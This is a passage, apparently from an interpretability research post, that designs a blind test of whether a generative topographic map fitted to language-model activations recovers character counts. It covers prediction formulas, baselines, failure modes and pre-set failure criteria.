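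*Stable representation of a naturalistic movie emerges from episodic activity* used a method from neuroscience that could be applied to activations. It fitted a one-dimensional spline to 80% of the data points and gave each remaining point the coordinate of the nearest place on the spline. Once shifted or flipped, these coordinates closely followed the time within the film.

For the character count, the analyst would reveal the counts for one set of texts only after fitting the map. The average count at node $k$, and the predicted count for a new activation $t$, would be

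$$\bar c_k = \frac{\sum_n R_{kn}\,c_n}{\sum_n R_{kn}}, \qquad \hat c(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(t)\,\bar c_k$$

where $c_n$ is the true count of token $n$ and $R_k(t)$ is the responsibility of node $k$ for $t$. If all counts from 1 to 150 are equally common, always guessing the middle gives a root-mean-square error of 43 characters. The labelled probes on Haiku had an error of 5, so a blind map should land somewhere between the two.

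A small error isn't enough, because unconnected clusters could also produce one. If each node covered a narrow range of counts but the nodes were in a jumbled order, the predictions would be good but the latent coordinate would be meaningless. The averages $\bar c_k$ must also rise or fall steadily along the line. In the opposite failure, the line folds back on itself, so that counts of 10 and 141 share a node, as does every other pair of counts that sum to 151. Each node would then average 75.5, and the error would be 43 even though the map could look perfectly smooth.

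The first principal component alone is a strong baseline. On a curve shaped like the random walk, it follows half a cosine, so it puts the counts in the right order. But a cosine is nearly flat at its ends, where a little noise causes a large error in the estimated count. With small, equal noise in every direction, a map that follows all six leading components would cut the error by a factor of 1.7 in the middle of the range and about 8.6 near a count of 8. If a GTM has found the curve, its advantage over the first component should therefore be largest at the two ends of the range.

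The analyst should set the criteria for failure before revealing the counts. A reasonable proposal is that the map fails if any of the following is true on new texts:

- The error is above 20 characters, nearly half the error of guessing.
- The rank correlation between node number and average count is below 0.9 in size.
- The error is no lower than that of the first principal component in the same subspace, with the same calibration.
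- Fewer than half of the random starts lead to the same order.

Running the test at three levels of difficulty would help locate the cause of a failure. The easiest version fits the 150 mean vectors, so a failure there points to the fitting method or the stiffness of the curve. The middle version fits single activations in a subspace found with labels from other texts. Failing this version after passing the easiest one points to the noise model. The hardest version uses no labels until scoring. If the map fails only there, other variation in the activations has probably obscured the curve, and the GTM would be unlikely to discover a similar curve that was not already known.
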